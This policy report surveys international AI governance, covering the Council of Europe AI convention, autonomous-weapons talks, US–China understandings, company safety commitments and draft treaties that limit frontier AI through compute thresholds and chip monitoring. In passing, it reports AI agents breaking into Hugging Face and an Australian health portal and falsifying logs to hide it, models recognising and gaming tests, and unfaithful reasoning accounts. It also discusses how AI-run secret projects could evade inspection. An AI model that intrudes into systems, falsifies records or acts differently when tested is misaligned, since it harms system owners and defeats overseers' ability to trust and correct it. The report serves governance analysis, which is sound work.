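The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius that September. It requires each party to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. It bans no particular system, and parties only have to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

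The duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention are strictest for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from all other companies, but may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the EU have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that a lack of clarity here is particularly risky because private companies play such a large part in developing and deploying AI.

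The exemptions matter more for the most advanced systems. The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. As Opinio Juris points out, the official commentary extends the national security exemption to any kind of organisation, so it could cover a company as well as an army.

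The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model far more capable than any in existence, and the convention would mostly not apply until the company made the model available. Some tests might bring a system within the convention's scope. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American state broadcaster.

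Each party has to set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about what the convention requires are supposed to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means, and there are no penalties. Hoffman and colleagues found that oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference to how well treaties worked, so the convention's procedures may not help either.

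Even these duties are not yet in force. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. If four more signatories, at least three of them member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

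The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Jimoh's work, explains that the convention is binding in form but so far mostly symbolic in function. Governments get credit for signing without having to change much at home. They may also be wary of the regular conference of the parties, which would start interpreting the convention once it took effect. Those interpretations could gradually narrow their choices while competitors were not bound by it.

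The EU had less reason to worry, because it had already passed the AI Act and intends to apply the convention to companies mainly through that law. Its ratification was therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the convention's exemptions, including the one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect.

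China cannot sign the convention, which is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the other states that helped to draft it. Once the convention is in force, the parties could invite China to join if they all agreed.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing them. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Supporters therefore hoped that the treaty's review conference that November would produce one.

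The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument. A group of government experts will work on it and report in 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says the group can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Until then the decision forbids nothing, although the laws of war, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, still apply to any weapon.

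The wording was a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The previous review conference, in 2021, had also avoided the word, agreeing instead to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days of meetings, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported. In five years, the states have moved from possible measures to an instrument. This time they had a report to work from, which the expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026 after three years of work on what an instrument might contain, according to a United Nations transcript.

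Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a treaty that would prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations. But several of the leading supporters softened their position in the last hours. A Brazilian diplomat said they feared leaving with nothing, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

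Russia did the most to block a stronger mandate. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the EU, so the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc adds that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats, and that France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributes the Russian and American positions to a wish for more freedom to develop the weapons.

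China has not fitted neatly into either camp. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that China wanted rules "on use only", which would let it develop and stockpile the weapons. Chinese working papers have also defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly, for example as ones that nobody can stop once they have started, and few real weapons may fit. At the 2025 talks, China, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Brazil, Norway and others wanted to drop it because the laws of war do not classify weapons by how lethal they are.

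The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes. Russia's use of this veto to block negotiations was odd, because a new protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, and Russia could have stayed out. Blocking the negotiations kept the other states from writing a rule for themselves, at least in that forum, and so from creating a standard that others might later apply to Russia.

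Supporters have more than enough countries to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. But if the main developers stayed out, the treaty would have the same participation problem as the landmine convention. It might still make the weapons harder to sell or defend in public, since the landmine ban had some effect of this kind on states that didn't join.

Compliance with any ban would also be hard to check. The same drone might attack a target picked by a person or by its software, and the wreckage may not show which. Campaigners say armed drones that can strike independently are already used in some conflicts.

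### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, so AI could still analyse signs of an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow its advice.

Outsiders would be unlikely to notice a breach. An inspector could confirm that a launch required a human order only by learning how the command system worked, which would also reveal how to disable it. This is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

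Both sides probably gave up very little by making the statement. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement may still have been useful as reassurance. A government that believes its rival is automating its nuclear response has more reason to automate its own, so this problem looks more like Rousseau's stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

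After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China said the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. After their next summit, in late September, the governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

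The channel does not directly restrain anyone, and much of it is still undefined. VOA asked several specialists what might trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two governments might be in touch often under Triolo's threshold, but perhaps hardly ever under Chan's.

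Triolo also pointed out that neither government can pass on what it does not know. Both would first need rules that make companies report serious incidents to them. In one recent case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and Australia's government did not learn of it until September. A rival government might have to wait longer than a friendly one like Australia's.

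A country would eventually discover many intrusions into its own systems, and could then tell that the other side had not reported them. It could not check for an accident inside a foreign laboratory in the same way. Channels can also fail when governments most need them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thought the AI channel could remain useful through periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

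Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In its more general account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

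Even if Xi accepted Bessent's exact words, they leave a great deal open. Neither government has publicly said what counts as a major operation or as human involvement. A general could arguably comply by approving an attack by a thousand drones and then letting each drone choose its own targets. This may be why the United States could agree in Shenzhen to human involvement and, in the same week, oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

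Lipson's work on informal agreements would predict this vagueness, but here it also weakens the reassurance that is the main thing the understanding could offer. A Chinese general would learn little from Bessent's interview about what American forces will refrain from doing. Bessent said that the agreement and the competition over AI would not affect each other. Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

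### What companies promised in Seoul

Some companies that build the most advanced AI systems have accepted limits of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time), and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and a few Chinese firms, the first of which was Zhipu.

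Each company promised to set the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish the result before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not reduce the risk enough. This is a real promise of restraint, though each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether it has reached it.

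Twelve of the 20 companies that promised to publish a safety framework had done so by the end of 2025, according to a count by METR, which evaluates AI models. xAI had released only a draft by the Paris summit and then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which followed some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. It faced no further consequences because the commitments contain no procedure for settling such disputes.

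It is much harder to say whether any company has kept the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous. Outsiders may never hear of a model that a company abandons, and a company that goes ahead will say its safeguards were good enough. Some companies have also made their restraint conditional. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a race, but if every company reserved the same right, one careless competitor could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

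In September 2025, California turned the promise to publish into law. Its act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The earlier promises presumably made the act easier to pass, because companies could hardly call a duty impossible after accepting it voluntarily.

Most of the large Chinese developers did not sign the safety commitments made in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate commitments through a domestic industry alliance. The two sets share some practices, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, but neither makes a company accountable to anyone in the other country.

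### The calls to pace development

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, using the phrase "pace the frontier", but did not yet commit to any particular limit. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so both companies had reason to want governments involved.

The first response in Washington was mostly hostile. CBS News reports that Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and added that whoever won AI would win. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. But a group of Democrats asked Johnson to delay the House's recess so that it could pass safeguards.

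Beijing objected for a different reason. According to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the United States and its partners should work "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because a lead would give them room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. Xi has nonetheless acknowledged the danger, warning in June of a "loss of control" of the technology.

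Amodei's proposal is a coherent strategy for the leading country, because a country with a large lead has room to be careful. But it is not mutual restraint in Barrett's sense, because China would have to accept staying behind, which it has already refused to do in nuclear arms control.

Republicans and Chinese officials rejected much the same proposal, Republicans because it would make the United States lose its lead and Chinese officials because it would preserve that lead. Each side could be right about a different version. A slowdown that bound only American companies would help China, while one that came with ever tighter limits on Chinese chips would help the United States.

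Some specialists think a slowdown is the wrong place to start. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that it might not be the right way to approach Chinese firms and officials, and suggested smaller steps, such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity and preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

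Sheehan's approach has the advantage that countries don't have to trust each other. It should work for dangers that each country faces mainly from its own systems, such as an AI agent that damages the country's own hospitals. It does less about the AI race, in which each government may think its security requires going faster.

### Which of these are norms yet?

Of the promises states have made to each other about AI, the promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons comes closest to being a norm. No nuclear power openly claims a right to let AI start a nuclear war, and a government caught preparing to do so would alarm its allies as well as its enemies. But others would probably not detect the preparations, so governments may seldom take that reaction into account.

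Support for rules on autonomous weapons is well past Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point of a third of all states, but the critical states are the ones that make the weapons. Russia and the United States do not share the expectation that a human must choose each target, and saying so has had few consequences for either. So far the norm has done little to restrain the countries that have the most such weapons, though it may restrain those that have few.

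Publishing a safety framework has become a modest norm among companies. Google insisted that it had kept its commitments when it could have said that they were voluntary, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, such a justification is evidence that a norm exists. There is no comparable evidence that the promise to stop has become a norm. Competitors will have little reason to believe that promise until a company gives up a valuable model because of its own threshold, or visibly suffers for refusing to.

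The calls to pace AI development are still at emergence, the first stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's model of how norms develop. Unusually, the campaigners run the companies that would have to slow down. They have expertise, and their willingness to slow their own companies may make them more convincing. But those companies also lead the field, and a rule that slowed everybody could protect their lead, so rivals have reason to suspect the campaigners' motives.

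The Trump–Xi understanding is too vague to count as a norm, because nobody could say with confidence what would violate it. The incident channel might produce a norm sooner, even though it forbids nothing. If one government reported an embarrassing accident and the other responded calmly, each would have some reason to expect a report after the next accident, and a government that stayed silent would then be expected to explain why.

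## What would a treaty restraining the development of advanced AI contain?

Governments have not yet promised to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but several researchers have drafted agreements that would do so. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025, but they sketch a gradual route towards it, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders.

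### What the draft forbids

Each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft restricts the steps that lead to such an AI. Its main measure is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations).

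| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

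The limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, partly because developers had released many of them for anyone to download and could not recall them. The treaty would still be very deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, since the leading AI companies would have to stop their main work.

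### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on training is of little use unless other countries can tell who has the chips to exceed it. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each party would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, though they might have to move small clusters into larger data centres.

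The figure of 16 H100 chips fits the limits on training. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Finding such small clusters is much harder than choosing the number. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is difficult to hide because of its size and power consumption, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, searches and informers.

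New chips would be easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could trace each chip from the factory to a declared facility. But China is building its own supply chain, which will make this harder.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use or rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Devices built into the chips might eventually allow remote monitoring, but by one estimate secure versions are two to five years away.

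Coe and Vaynman describe a problem in which inspectors learn too much. Verification that shows only whether a chip is training a model is a promising answer, because it reveals little that would help in an attack. The early years would be riskier, because inspectors would need continuous physical access.

### Who decides, and what happens to a violator

The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body. Other states might join the council later. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

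The requirement for consensus is a serious weakness. If a party suspected a hidden site, the council could order an inspection with 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But its two members, China and the United States, would both have to agree, so each could block inspections on its own territory and any finding that it had broken the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar flaw, since the Soviet Union could veto complaints made under it.

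*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this. It sets the same limits on training but has a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority of the council could send inspectors anywhere. This would improve enforcement, but the two leading AI powers would presumably be less willing to join a treaty under which others could outvote them.

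Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then impose extra monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A single party could take these on credible evidence, without waiting for the council, and in an emergency it could skip sanctions. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. The other parties would promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

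When one party breaches a treaty, the usual remedy is to let the others stop complying too, but here that would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. Using force against the violator avoids that problem but leaves a grave decision to one government and its intelligence, which can be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003.

The draft treaty also has to restrain states that never join. The draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It would therefore deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Montreal Protocol used similar trade restrictions, but restricting chips would do more than penalize non-members, because a state without chips cannot easily train a dangerous model.

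Non-members could also face protective actions, but the legal basis for these is doubtful. Parties can waive their own right to object to a strike but not a non-member's. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, which does not include training a model.

### Limits on research

Controlling chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and a job that once took two years on 16 H100s would take nine days on the same chips.

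The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to make a halt last.

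*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support compliance. Compliance is difficult to check because research leaves few physical traces. Around half of the new methods behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that much without declaring it.

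Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters. Scher suggests that inspectors read the code for training runs in declared data centres and look for methods that were unknown before the ban. A secret project could still invent a new method but could not use it on the largest clusters without being discovered.

People may be easier to watch than experiments. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview them, station auditors in the companies that employ them, and offer rewards and asylum to whistleblowers. Resident auditors and whistleblower rewards both have precedents in the United States, where regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978 and the financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

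Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years under the ban would bring no more progress than one year did before. But this guess is about human researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project run mostly by AI would have few employees who could report it, and would need only hidden chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

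The 2025 draft was meant to stop development before models could do research themselves. Once they can, inspectors have to check what people use existing models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

### What the checks would cost

Some of these measures, such as a secure channel for whistleblowers, intrude on hardly anyone. Others would change how the whole research profession works, and researchers might have to use computers that record their activity and work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher also considers sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

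The treaty would also affect the public, because automated filters would have to screen what users type into models and what the models produce to catch AI systems doing banned research. The filters could pass only suspicious cases to a human, which would protect most people's privacy most of the time. But Scher warns that a government could use the same tools for political repression, and they would already be in place.

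The main harm to legitimate science would probably come from overcautious officials. Researchers working close to what the treaty prohibits would have to register their plans and submit their results for review before publication. It is hard to predict what a discovery will lead to. For example, a more efficient way to train a medical model might also work for a general one. Officials who feared a mistake would therefore have reason to refuse harmless projects.

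A strict ban might also block some of the safety research that the halt is supposed to make time for. Blomquist and colleagues pointed out that studying how a model works internally can help people build a more powerful one.

### When should the agreement end?

A treaty that halts AI development and so gives up large benefits needs to specify when its purpose has been achieved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight earlier treaty regimes, including those on nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

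The parties would first have to agree on what the treaty is for. One government might join because it fears losing control of AI, another because it fears engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. They could accept the same limit on training and still disagree about when to lift it.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a treaty by whether they capture the level of danger, whether they leave states enough freedom, whether everyone can tell when they are met, and whether they have worked before, roughly in that order of importance. A condition can be easy to check and still miss the danger. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a treaty that used the first result as its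 condition would have ended too early.

Counting accidents is a flawed way of deciding when to end the treaty. A low count under the restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen once they were lifted, and anyone who wanted to prolong the agreement could stage an accident. A fixed end date is simple, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

Finke considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent. It had a fixed term, could be extended, and let a party leave after extraordinary events, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Finke recommends the same structure with shorter periods. Scher and colleagues set no end date.

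| | START | Finke's proposal | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15 years | 5 years | Unlimited |
| Extension | 5 years | 2 years | Not needed |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 4 months | 12 months |

During the five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would then have to accept those conditions. The idea comes from the ozone treaties, where states first committed to research in 1985 and agreed on binding cuts two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order, so the limits would come first and the conditions for lifting them later.

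If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that had lost interest would only have to refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the limits would lapse as New START's did. An agreement with no end date avoids this, but states may hesitate to join one. The draft suggests lifting the halt only after researchers have built a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), and accepts that this could take decades.

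The notice periods differ because the proposals guard against different states. Finke is concerned that a state outside the treaty could build a data centre big enough to match the leaders. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so parties need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues are more concerned about the state that leaves. They would require it to spend its 12 months' notice handing over or disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment, a duty that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to cooperate, but its refusal would give the others an early warning.

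### A pause that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would test every model above a compute threshold during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Development could continue unless an institute found the risk unacceptable, in which case the state would have to make sure the developer paused.

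This design keeps the benefits of models that turn out to be safe. It also lets governments that disagree about the danger sign the same text, because a government that expects the tests to find no danger would expect to lose little by joining.

But the treaty could work only as well as its tests. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably won't help anyone make a weapon, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, so states could still dispute what a worrying result meant. Models have also become better at recognising tests, as Scher notes, and may behave differently during them.

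The governments running the tests would also have a conflict of interest. The most sensitive tests require security clearance, so institutes may be able to run them only on models developed in their own country. Each government would then mostly be judging its own companies, knowing that a pause could give a foreign rival the lead. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would need to recognise one another's results, but rival governments would have little reason to trust results that favour each other's companies.

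### A framework with protocols to follow

States that cannot yet agree on limits could begin with a framework convention, which sets broad aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who think one convention could cover safety, research and the sharing of benefits, whereas separate treaties might conflict. To keep the convention from being too vague, they would list the protocols at the start, set deadlines for negotiating them, and create a body to verify compliance.

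A framework convention suits a subject on which the science is unsettled and political will is weak. But it restrains nobody until the first serious protocol takes effect, and a deadline for negotiating a protocol does not oblige states to agree on one. The ozone convention led to a serious protocol quickly, largely because the industrial countries already wanted cuts, but the climate convention has had much more trouble. An AI convention that set no limits could also do harm if governments pointed to it as proof that they had acted.

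### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes instead that states build their AI agents to follow orders except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse.

A government could then promise, for example, that its AI agents would never attack another country's power grid, and it would not have to let foreigners watch everything the agents do. This would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. It would also prevent agents from breaking a treaty on their own initiative to help their government, which other states might mistake for a deliberate violation by that government.

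AI models already interpret international law fairly well. In one trial, organisers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading student competition, and the arguments received average to excellent marks. But a model's account of its reasoning can be false. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify customary law without having used that method to reach their answers. An AI agent might also conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it because the treaty binds only states. To prevent this, the article proposes naming the covered agents in the treaty and treating their actions as the state's own.

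A harder problem is proving that a state, including all its ministries, uses only the agents it promised to use. The design also controls what agents do, but not how powerful they become. It might work best alongside a ban on research, since agents that refused to do banned research would leave a secret project with fewer workers, though a state determined to cheat would use different agents.

### The case against a binding treaty

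One objection is that any precise rule will soon be out of date. Proposals for an international compute threshold range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger starts. If negotiations took seven years, as they did for SALT II, and training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a limit chosen at the start would be about 2,000 times too loose by the end. Developers can also improve results by using more computation when a model runs, which a limit on training does not cover.

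Treaty drafters can keep the rules current by letting officials revise them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the council approved it. A government would therefore have to sign without knowing what it might later have to forbid.

One objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. American and Chinese inspectors could each stop any sizeable training run in any member country. The council could amend the agreement for everyone, so France or India would be bound by whatever the United States and China agreed. Governments would also gain new powers at home to watch researchers and control computing.

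Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because a group of perhaps fewer than a dozen people might gain unrivalled power by building a superintelligence they can control. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is far off would see the treaty as sure to concentrate power now in order to prevent a concentration that may never happen.

People who doubt the danger will also care more about the benefits lost. The draft would leave existing models in use and allow exceptions for areas such as medicine. But it would stop progress in general-purpose systems, possibly for decades, and these systems can be useful in fields their developers didn't anticipate. If better AI would have led to new treatments, people would die waiting for them.

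The paper argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up the benefits of advanced AI. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The case for a treaty also depends on how much of the risk it would remove. A treaty with an even chance of failing might remove only half the risk, while everyone would give up the benefits for as long as it lasted.

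Some scholars doubt that binding international law is suited to restraining advanced AI at all. Those reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues cite rivalry between the main powers and slow ratification, and would rather strengthen the existing mix of voluntary standards, summits and institutes. Hoffman and colleagues' review of how treaties have performed gives their view some support.

Even a record as good as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's might not be enough. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, a standard that no arms treaty has met over several decades. If their proposed treaty failed, careful developers would already have stopped, and the first superintelligence might come from a government willing to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between living with the risk of a secret project and leaving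 the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A treaty could still be worth having even if some projects evaded it. A project that has to hide its chips and recruit in secret should progress more slowly than today's companies, which don't have to do either. The delay would be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control advanced AI, but much less so if the ban on research also slowed that work.

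## Could such a treaty hold between the United States and China?

Any agreement to halt or slow AI would depend mostly on the United States and China, and each suspects the other would use it to get ahead. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, argued in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown. He said of any Chinese promise about AI that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

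Chinese critics see a slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance. The state-run Global Times called Dario Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" because it came with continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules also bind its own companies.

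Washington could meet that demand without relying on trust. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. He argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

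The argument over dominance is harder to settle. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Better inspections would not remove this conflict, because even with full visibility the two governments would still disagree about who should be ahead.

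### Checks in place of trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries do not need to trust each other. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but says cheating only has to be likely enough to be detected, and the consequences serious enough, that each government does better by complying.

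She also proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating their own tests. When a sign appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified work. This arrangement would probably be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. But many of the signs would appear first inside companies, where a foreign government could not see them without inspectors or very good spies.

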